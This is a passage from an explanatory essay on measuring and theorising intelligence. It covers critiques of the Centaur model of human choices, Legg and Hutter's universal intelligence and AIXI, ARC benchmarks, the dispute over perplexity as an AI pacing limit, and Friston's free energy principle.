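Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur further on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they left only the list of keys pressed, it beat the specialised models on two. Finally, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, and Centaur still predicted people's actual choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding conclude that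 Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

The last test is weaker than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and the person in the transcript doesn't press J every time, so a good predictor should disregard the instruction to do so. Centaur also did significantly better with the real instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it makes some use of them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) separates two possible shortcuts that the earlier tests did not distinguish. A model might need only the history of choices, or it might predict choices from the regular layout of the text without using what the sentences mean.

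A model can also predict people's choices well and still behave nothing like them when it generates its own. Suppose someone playing two slot machines chooses the left one 55 times, notices that the right one has started paying better, and chooses the right one 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it were used to play the game, it would never switch machines.

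In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur behaves like the learners whose choices it predicts. In one task, the player chose between two machines that paid out 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but Llama behaved more like the learner when each model played by itself. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. They also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players have to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made many more errors than people do, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

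Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur failed to show the main human pattern in the horizon task, which is to explore more when more turns remain. This conflicts with the favourable simulation by Binz and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total points and a measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often the better machine was chosen as the turns ran out. Similar totals can come from quite different sequences of choices.

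Other critics tested Centaur against basic human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports that it could recall far more digits than the seven or so people usually manage, and that it gave superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that it behaves implausibly because it has nothing corresponding to the constraints on a human mind. ACT-R would be unlikely to make the same mistakes, since the facts in its memory fade and each rule takes time to apply.

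Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether other language models could match people on the two-step task as well as Centaur does. The models had no training on the task but could look up a description of it. They came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. They also matched brain scans about as well. If such different systems all fit the data, a good fit is weak evidence about how people do the task.

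### Whether Centaur could become a theory

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that better test results wouldn't make Centaur a theory of cognition. They think such a theory has to describe mechanisms in cognitive terms, such as a memory that fades or a rule that fires, and Centaur doesn't. They call Centaur a path towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Several of them have a stake in the kind of theory they favour. Lebiere helped to write the Common Model, and Stocco tested it.

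Their strongest argument is about the results a theory rules out. In any serious theory of memory, an event doesn't become easier to recall simply because time has passed. Every term $t_k^{-0.5}$ in ACT-R's equation shrinks over time, so people who remembered better after a longer wait would be evidence against ACT-R. If a dataset contained such people, Centaur could learn to predict them just as readily. And if its predictions failed, researchers wouldn't know whether the cause was the data, the training method or some of the 70 billion parameters. The paper's title borrows the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for an idea too vague to test.

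The title goes too far if it means that Centaur can't make a wrong prediction, since Namazova's team found several. But those failures didn't refute any particular claim about the mind, which is what matters for a theory. Orr and colleagues also overstate how freely the model can fit the data when they count 7,000 parameters per choice, because training changed only about 105 million parameters, or ten per choice.

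Orr and colleagues' comparison of Centaur with people is more damaging. In one experiment, people saw a colour on a screen and had to press a button quickly or hold back. Centaur read sentences such as "You see colour1 and press nothing". Nobody has given the written version to people, so nobody knows whether it uses the same abilities. Centaur also stops learning when its training ends, and its response time depends on the computer it runs on. Orr and colleagues therefore reject the claim that it meets most of Newell's criteria for a theory of mind, which include learning from the environment and operating in real time. They also complain that Binz's team did not compare it with any models built in ACT-R or Soar. That comparison would be useful, and defenders of the architectures could run it too.

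In both the Nature paper and the earlier preprint, *Centaur* (2024), Binz's team call turning the model into a unified theory the next step, so they don't claim to have one yet. Their best answer to the charge that the model can't be turned into a theory is an experiment in which people used experts' ratings to choose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time, rated each product 1 or 0. The team prompted DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain people's choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more 1s and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert.

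This rule predicted people better than the three in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. So the team looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. For example, if product A scores 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B scores 0, 1, 1, 1, the rule picks B, but the person picked A, which the best expert had recommended. The team replaced the rule with a blend of two scores. One counts the 1s, giving 2 for A and 3 for B. The other weights the experts at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, giving 1.125 for A and 0.875 for B. If the second score has weight $\sigma$ and the first $1 - \sigma$, A wins when

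$$0.25\,\sigma > 1 - \sigma, \qquad \text{that is, when } \sigma > 0.8$$

On a measure that penalises both errors and extra parameters, where lower is better, the blend scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and DeepSeek-R1's rule 181.7. The blend, a formula that fits on one line, did as well as the huge network Centaur.

The blend is a claim about how people decide that an experiment could disprove. Centaur helped researchers find it, so the model can contribute to theory without being a theory itself. But people still had to spot the pattern, and the formula covers only one experiment. A unified theory would need the formulas for many experiments to follow from the same principles, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will.

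### Predicting a brain and explaining it

Neuroscientists are now taking the same approach with brain recordings. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that researchers can adapt to many uses. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents one that predicts how a person's brain will respond to almost any sight or sound. Stanford scientists plan to collect data for five years to train a model of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible and how useful the model would be. Teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

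In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models will also help explain the brain. According to The Transmitter, they also discussed whether that requires a model of the body.

The case for prediction is partly practical. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and biologists find it very useful. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, in The Transmitter, raises the possibility that accurate predictions will lead to new drugs and brain-stimulation methods that nobody fully understands. Patients could still benefit from them. People also want short theories partly because their memory is limited. Hodgkin and Huxley described a nerve cell's electrical pulse with four variables, few enough to think about, but the brain may not have a description that short.

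The case against such models is that researchers learn from what they can apply to a new problem. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives the example of telling a child to pull in their arms and legs to spin faster on a chair. The law behind this advice, conservation of angular momentum, also applies to skaters and planets. If a brain model's knowledge is spread across millions of parameters, nobody can apply it to another animal or a machine without training another model.

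Tide tables show the difference between prediction and explanation. In the 1870s William Thomson designed a machine that predicted the tides at a port by adding up regular waves, using astronomy for their timing and past measurements at the port for their heights. It worked very well, but an engineer couldn't use the measured heights to work out how a new breakwater would change the tide. For that, the engineer needed to know how water moves through the harbour. A prediction serves as an explanation when it still holds after someone changes the system and researchers can say which part of their account made it hold.

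Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues that neuroscientists should study AI models as they study fruit flies, by altering them and observing the effects. One method, brain-tuning, adjusts a language model until its internal patterns resemble recordings from people doing a natural task. But researchers can learn about human genes from flies because flies and people inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. A language model shares no such ancestry with the brain, so researchers would have to check any finding from the model in a brain.

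The question about the body also concerns changes to the system. When the hospital newcomer turns a corner, the signals from their eyes, legs and inner ear change, and the brain responds to those changes. A model trained on recordings of people lying in a scanner could predict their responses to a film of the corridor very well, but its training data would include no examples of what happens when the person decides where to look next.

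## Formal measures of intelligence

Psychologists can score a model like Centaur by how closely it matches people, but that doesn't help compare a person with a rat, or with a program that solves problems no person can. IQ doesn't help either, because it ranks people against other people. Machines may differ from us and from one another by many orders of magnitude, and a machine's IQ would fall whenever the others being ranked improved. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would work for humans, dogs, flies and chatbots.

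Legg and Hutter took one idea for their measure of intelligence from research on animals. Experimenters can't explain a task to a rat, so they guide it with food, and the measure uses rewards for the same reason. The drawback is that an agent can score badly either because it can't do the task or because it hasn't worked out what the task is.

### Universal intelligence

Let $V^\pi_\mu$ be the total reward that an agent $\pi$ can expect in an environment $\mu$, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1 in any environment. We could measure how well the agent does in general by adding up $V^\pi_\mu$ over every environment a computer could simulate. These environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and any fixed weight above zero would add up to infinity.

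Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen reference machine, which we can think of as a programming language. The weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. As long as no complete program is also the beginning of another, these weights add up to no more than 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

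$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

Some IQ tests already reward a preference for simplicity. In Raven's progressive matrices, people see a series of shapes and pick the one that comes next. Almost any choice would fit some rule, but the correct answer is the one that fits the simplest rule.

Suppose there are only two environments, both of them hospital basements where the agent turns left or right at each junction. In the steady basement, turning left always pays. In the alternating basement, left and right pay in turn, starting with left. One agent, the left-turner, always goes left. Another, the alternator, goes left, right, left, right. Each earns 1 in the basement that suits it and 0.5 in the other. If the steady basement has a complexity of 2 bits and the alternating one 4 (real programs would be much longer), then

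$$\Upsilon(\text{left-turner}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.28$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{alternator}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 1 \approx 0.19$$

so the left-turner is more intelligent.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with the weights $2^{-K}$, lowers the weight of any environment that makes its observations unlikely, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across the weighted environments. In this example, it first turns left, which earns a reward in both basements. At the next junction, the odds are four to one that it is in the steady basement, so it turns left again. If it gets no reward, it rules out the steady basement and makes no more mistakes. It misses a reward on at most one turn, so over a long run it scores about 0.31.

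### Changing the reference machine

Complexity depends on the programming language. The steady basement has the shorter program in a language with a built-in command for repeating an action, but the alternating basement could have the shorter one in a language with a built-in command for switching. If the steady basement then takes 4 bits and the alternating one 2, the left-turner scores 0.19 and the alternator 0.28, which reverses their ranking even though the agents and the basements haven't changed.

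A standard theorem shows that changing languages adds at most the length of a translator to any complexity, because any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if it has a translator. This makes little difference for a long file. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the complexity is an exponent, so a translator of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, could change a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$.

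Jan Leike and Hutter showed how bad the consequences can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Suppose turning left reliably pays 0.1, and turning right pays 1 unless the building contains a trap that ends all reward for good after the first right turn. If AIXI gives the trap a probability $p$, it will try turning right only if

$$1 - p > 0.1$$

If a language has very short descriptions of buildings with traps, $p$ can exceed 0.9. AIXI then always turns left, and because it never tries turning right, it never finds out that there was no trap. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable reference machine can lock AIXI into any computable behaviour like this, as long as the behaviour keeps earning some reward. They also proved that any computable agent, however unintelligent, can score as close as we like to the maximum on some reference machine.

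AIXI is optimal only relative to a reference machine, which is the language used to describe possible environments. No known principle singles out one language as the natural choice, although nobody would choose one designed to describe traps.

Even with an agreed language, nobody could calculate the scores, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, we could use it to write a program of perhaps 10,000 bits that searches all possible strings for one with a complexity of more than a million bits, and prints it. But this program would itself be a 10,000-bit description of the string, so the string's complexity couldn't be over a million. Researchers therefore have to approximate the scores. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness built a prototype test that generates random programs in a tiny language and runs agents in the environments those programs define.

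### Whether simple environments should count for more

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to define intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions across many environments, but they reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they point out that people disagree about what "simple" means.

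In July 2025 only 67 per cent of the households in the main US employment survey responded. Suppose 60 per cent of those who respond to such a survey answer yes to some question. The simplest assumption is that the others would have answered in the same way, which gives 60 per cent for everyone. But the true figure could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if none of the others would have said yes, to 73 per cent, if all of them would have. Asking more households won't narrow this range if a third of them still don't respond.

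Decision theorists start by discarding any option that another option matches in every environment and beats in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this eliminates no agents when we allow every computable environment, because for any agent, some environment gives reward only for doing exactly what that agent does. Dominitz and Manski stress that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options. For example, a cautious agent might earn 0.7 in both basements. With the original weights it scores 0.22, less than the left-turner's 0.28. But its worst result is 0.7 and the left-turner's is 0.5, so someone who wanted to avoid bad outcomes could reasonably prefer it.

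This is a strong objection if the weights are meant as beliefs about the world. Legg and Hutter could instead defend them as a convention, like the marks an examiner assigns to each question. That would be legitimate, but people who chose different weights could then rank the same agents differently.

If a measure gives every environment the same weight, no agent can learn anything useful. Suppose a basement has three junctions, and at each one either left or right is rewarded, which makes eight possible basements. Whichever turns were rewarded at the first two junctions, two of the eight basements fit, and left is rewarded at the third junction in only one of them. An agent that expects patterns to continue therefore does no better on average than one that expects them to break. David Wolpert proved general results of this kind in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

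The theorems show that nobody can justify a learning method without assuming something about which problems will come up, so Dominitz and Manski are right to ask where Legg and Hutter's assumption comes from. The theorems don't apply to universal intelligence, because its weights are unequal. They also leave room for a learning method that works well in every environment people care about. Weighting all environments equally gives nearly all the weight to ones without any pattern. Among long sequences of lefts and rights, for example, fewer than one in a thousand has a description even 11 bits shorter than the sequence itself. An agent can do badly in patternless environments and still be very good in all the others.

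### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently an agent learns to solve problems. He restricted the problems to ones that people could face.

For agents that reach the same level of skill, a simplified version of Chollet's formula is

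$$I = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{G}{P + E}$$

Here $G$ is how far the task goes beyond what the agent practised, $P$ is how much relevant knowledge it started with, and $E$ is how much relevant information it got from experience. Suppose a newcomer and a robot both learn to find their way around a hospital, with $G = 0.6$ and $P = 0.2$ for each. If $E = 0.1$ for the newcomer and $E = 2.8$ for the robot, which practised in thousands of simulated hospitals, the newcomer scores 2 and the robot scores 0.2. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either.

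The ARC tests are a practical substitute. Each puzzle in the original 2019 version and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "the largest shape turns red", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of things like objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule. The designers thus try to keep $P$ equal and $E$ small, so that differences in scores come from differences in efficiency. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, also plots scores against the cost per task on its *Leaderboard*. In March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing.

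AI systems have since caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in results published on 4 December. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested separately, scored 100 per cent.

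The puzzles were secret, so memorised answers can't explain these scores. But a score on ARC doesn't include $P$ or $E$. Competitors know the format and can generate thousands of practice puzzles, as the 2025 winners did. Under Chollet's formula, that practice would lower their score. The results are therefore good evidence that machines can solve unfamiliar puzzles of this kind, but weaker evidence about how efficiently they learned to.

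Another problem with the ARC-AGI-3 results is the harness, the software that shows a model the game, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers. EconoTimes (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The first came from the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The second came from an adapter for the developer's own system, with a different setting for how much the model reasons.

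OpenAI had already been puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when the history grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

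People would also do badly at these games if they kept forgetting their own reasoning, and nobody would conclude that they had become less intelligent. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are defensible. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter better shows what a complete system can do. Chollet's definition applies to whole systems, so it is consistent with either result. But because the same model can score 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the set-up, the test does not isolate the model's intelligence.

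### Prediction and compression

In November 2026 the leading AI companies were discussing limits on how quickly their models should improve, and they needed a numerical measure to set the limits by. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

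*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate perplexity using the sentence "I really like chocolate". We show the model "I really like", look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and do the same for every other word. We then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. The perplexity is $2^2 = 4$, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely words.

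The same numbers measure compression. As Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains, a program that uses the model's probabilities can store a text $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ in almost exactly

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid \text{earlier words})$$

bits, by giving likely words shorter codes. Our three words would take 6 bits. A model that predicts better makes the file shorter, so training a model to predict text is also training it to compress text.

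Compression connects perplexity to universal intelligence. AIXI predicts by mixing the predictions of all computable sources, with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ for source $\mu$. The probability $M(x)$ that the mixture gives to a text can't be smaller than the contribution of any one source, so

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad -\log_2 M(x) \le K(\mu) - \log_2 \mu(x)$$

If the true source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the mixture needs at most 1,000 more bits to encode a text than a predictor given the source from the start, even if the text is a billion words long. Changing the reference machine changes this limit, but that hardly matters for a long text.

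AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictor with a method of choosing actions. A poor choice of reference machine is most harmful when AIXI acts, because a false belief that an action leads to a trap can stop AIXI from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts the text chosen for the test.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had excluded from their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. This means perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year before that date and 14 per cent a year after it.

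Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan values loss as a research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But loss doesn't account for the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things.

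The strongest evidence for this objection comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures below. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
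| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), and companies could spend the time between limits finding better ways to train.

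Companies might also game the measure by making a model's perplexity artificially high. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real words a probability of zero. Perplexity can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that it doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The hesitant one gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two. The confident one gives it 0.9 on nine questions and 0.001 on the last. The confident model gets more answers right, but its average loss is 0.79 and the hesitant model's is 0.59, because one confident mistake adds so much to the loss.

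Perplexity still has some use. Du (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, provided they shared the same training text, design and way of dividing text into pieces. Some abilities appeared only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. OpenAI's models broke this pattern because training after the prediction stage had changed. Ivanov estimated the effect of such changes from 19 models whose parameters are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best public models improved by 13.3. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, which might be enough for a policy meant to slow AI down rather than stop it.

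Companies can't yet compare their loss figures, though, because each uses its own text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the result also depends on how the text is divided into pieces. Makers of early thermometers could all check their instruments in melting ice. AI companies could agree on a common text for the same purpose, but they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

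Kaplan proposes replacing a single limit with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover more of what matters, but the index brings back the problem of choosing benchmarks and their weights. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. With a theory that made such predictions, the companies could work out which limit would keep models from gaining a dangerous ability.

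### Equal scores, different agents

Any of these measures can give the same score to agents that work quite differently. In a test with 20 junctions, where the agent learns after each turn whether it was rewarded, one agent might use AIXI's method for the two basements, which fits in a few lines of code. Another might look up each move in a table with an entry for every possible series of results, a little over a million in all. If a programmer fills in the table by running the first agent's code, both agents will make the same moves and get the same score in every environment.

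An agent that follows a rule and one that looks up its moves in a table differ at the twenty-first junction, where the rule still works but the table has no entry. We can't tell from their test scores which agent will cope there, because universal intelligence depends only on what an agent does in the environments we count, not on how it chooses its moves.

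## Free energy, reward and bounded rationality as general principles

A theory of intelligence has to explain how an agent chooses its actions, and researchers have proposed three general principles that might explain this for both brains and machines. In each, the agent minimizes or maximizes some quantity. Karl Friston proposes that it minimizes free energy, while many machine learning researchers propose that it maximizes reward. In work on bounded rationality, the agent maximizes the benefit of thinking minus a penalty for the effort it takes.

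### Free energy

Suppose the hospital newcomer comes to a corridor that is equally likely to lead to the canteen or to a ward, and hears plates clattering. The chance of hearing this is 0.8 in a canteen corridor and 0.2 in a ward corridor. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{canteen} \mid \text{clatter}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.8$$

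The 0.5 on the bottom is the overall probability of the clatter. Its negative logarithm, about 0.693, is the surprise.

A brain has to consider far more than two possibilities, and adding them all up could take impossibly long. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, describes a way round this that began in physics and spread to machine learning. The agent starts with a rough belief $q$ and adjusts it to lower the variational free energy

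$$F(q) = \underbrace{\sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s \mid o)}}_{\text{gap}} \; \underbrace{-\ln p(o)}_{\text{surprise}}$$

where $s$ is the hidden state of the world, $o$ is the observation and $p(s \mid o)$ is the posterior, the exact answer from Bayes' rule. The gap is zero when the belief is exact and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than the surprise. The agent doesn't need to know the posterior, because the two terms combine into $\sum_s q(s) \ln [q(s)/p(o,s)]$, and it can calculate $p(o,s)$, the probability of a state and the observation together, one state at a time.

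When the newcomer first hears the plates, their belief is still 50–50, so

$$F = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.693 \approx 0.223 + 0.693 = 0.916$$

Once the belief in the canteen reaches 0.8, the gap is zero and free energy is 0.693. An overconfident belief of 0.95 would raise free energy again, to 0.787.

Changing the belief can't lower free energy any further, because the newcomer has already heard the clatter. But they can affect what they observe next. In Friston's account of action, active inference, an agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which in its usual form is

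$$G = -(\text{expected information gain}) - \text{average of } \ln p(o)$$

Here $p(o)$ is how strongly the agent "expects" each outcome, and it also measures how much the agent prefers that outcome. Suppose the newcomer gives lunch a probability of 0.9 and hunger 0.1. If they stand still, they are certain to go hungry and learn nothing, so $G = -\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. If they walk down a corridor that has an even chance of leading to the canteen, the second term averages 1.20. They also learn where the canteen is, an information gain of 0.69, which reduces $G$ to 0.51. Walking has the lower $G$, so the newcomer sets off.

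*The Problems with Prediction* discusses a well-known puzzle for this account, which is why creatures that act to avoid surprise don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual answer is that a living creature expects food, warmth and company, so a dark room would soon become very surprising. Gershman points out that this answer relies heavily on the word "expects". Someone born into poverty may rightly expect to lack basic goods without wanting to. Free energy theorists suppose that evolution has made us treat bad outcomes as improbable, since ancestors who spent much time in them left fewer children. But if theorists can set the probabilities to match an agent's desires, the account becomes ordinary decision theory in a different notation.

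### Neurons in a dish

Early experiments on cultured neurons, such as those in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, found behaviour consistent with the free energy principle. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, then tried to predict what such neurons would do.

The team grew cells from the brains of rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. A computer switched two hidden sources on and off at random, and 32 of the electrodes passed mixtures of them to the cells. Half of these electrodes followed source 1 with probability 75 per cent and source 2 otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. In each of 100 sessions, the cells received one pattern a second for 256 seconds. Some neurons gradually came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2, although they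 received only the mixtures.

To apply the principle, Isomura and colleagues treated a neuron's firing as a belief about whether a source is on, and its connections as beliefs about which electrodes go with which source. The neuron's firing threshold stood for the prior, the belief before any evidence about how often a source is on. In a simulation, learning was worse when the prior was 0.2 or 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. Real cells also learned less well after drugs made them less or more excitable.

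The team then used data from only the first ten sessions to calculate how the connections would change if they kept lowering free energy. The calculated connections were within 4 per cent of the team's later estimates, and the model predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in session 100. A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the study the most direct evidence yet that cultured networks perform this kind of inference.

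The team estimated the connections by fitting the same model to the cells' firing rather than measuring them directly, so the 4 per cent is less impressive than the 80 per cent. Another theory could also pass the test if it led to the same learning rule, which strengthens connections between cells that fire together and keeps their overall activity in balance. Still, the claim that firing and learning both lower the same quantity passed a test it could have failed.

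### The triple equivalence

A network that can separate two sources is still far from one that can plan a route or add up a bill. Isomura (2024), in *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence*, tries to close this gap by connecting neural networks and Bayesian inference with Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. With enough tape, such machines can carry out any computation.

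Isomura starts with the equation for a network's activity and works backwards to a quantity that the activity lowers. For a certain class of networks, this quantity has the same mathematical form as variational free energy. Isomura then does the same for a class of Turing machines and finds the same form. Activity in the network's middle layer corresponds to the machine's current state, the connections to the output layer to its tape, output activity to reading the tape, and fast changes in those connections to writing on it.

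In one simulation, a network received 16-digit binary numbers as handwritten digits and learned to keep a running total. In another, networks with different genes reproduced according to how accurately they added, and the best gene took over the population. Isomura also switched at random between ten hidden machines. The network learned the rules of all ten and could identify which one was producing its current input.

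This equivalence is much like a duality in physics, but it doesn't predict which algorithm a brain will learn or how much experience it will need. The simulated worlds were also unusually easy to learn, because they consisted of the kind of machine that the networks could imitate. Isomura's plain-language account, *Triple equivalence integrates three major theories of intelligence*, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the free energy principle alone is enough for intelligence.

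### Whether free energy excludes anything

The complete class theorem lets us describe any system that minimises a loss function under uncertainty as a Bayesian reasoner with some set of assumptions. Isomura and colleagues accept that the free energy principle can therefore describe practically any biological data. If a rat ignores its food, for example, a theorist can say that it expected to be hungry. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, identifies this generality as the main criticism of the principle.

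Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, agree that the principle isn't a falsifiable theory and say it was never meant to be one. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which gives a ball's path only once a physicist has specified the forces on the ball. Similarly, a neuroscientist has to specify a generative model, the assumptions an agent uses to explain its observations, and that model can be wrong. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, also present the principle as a formal modelling tool. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff report that its users still disagree about whether its models are roughly accurate descriptions or useful fictions.

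The comparison with physics is fair, but it limits what the free energy principle can do for a theory of intelligence. Friston and colleagues derive it for anything that keeps returning to characteristic states and has a boundary between inside and outside. A principle that general can't by itself explain why one such thing is more intelligent than another. The explanation has to come from the generative models, and different researchers choose different ones.

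Gershman shows why it is hard to know which of the theory's assumptions to credit or blame when a prediction succeeds or fails. Free energy theorists are best known for predictive coding, the idea that higher brain areas send predictions down and lower areas send errors back up. To derive it, they must assume that the brain's model has layers, that beliefs follow bell curves and treat different quantities as independent, and that the brain improves these beliefs in small steps that reduce free energy, which they replace with a simpler approximation. Predictive coding has a good deal of experimental support, but if it failed, any of these assumptions could be at fault. Some of them do lead to distinctive errors. An agent that treats height and weight as independent will misjudge people in predictable ways, and a similar shortcut applied to a series of events makes beliefs depend on the order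 of the evidence, as people's sometimes do.

Colombo and Wright (2016), in *Explanatory pluralism*, test the claim that free energy unifies the study of the brain on the case of dopamine, a chemical messenger. Neuroscientists have three well-developed hypotheses about it:

- Dopamine supports motivation and, indirectly, pleasure. Psychiatrists use this idea in studying depression and schizophrenia.
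- It makes things "wanted", which is different from making them liked. This helps to explain addicts who crave a drug.
- It signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and so drives learning.

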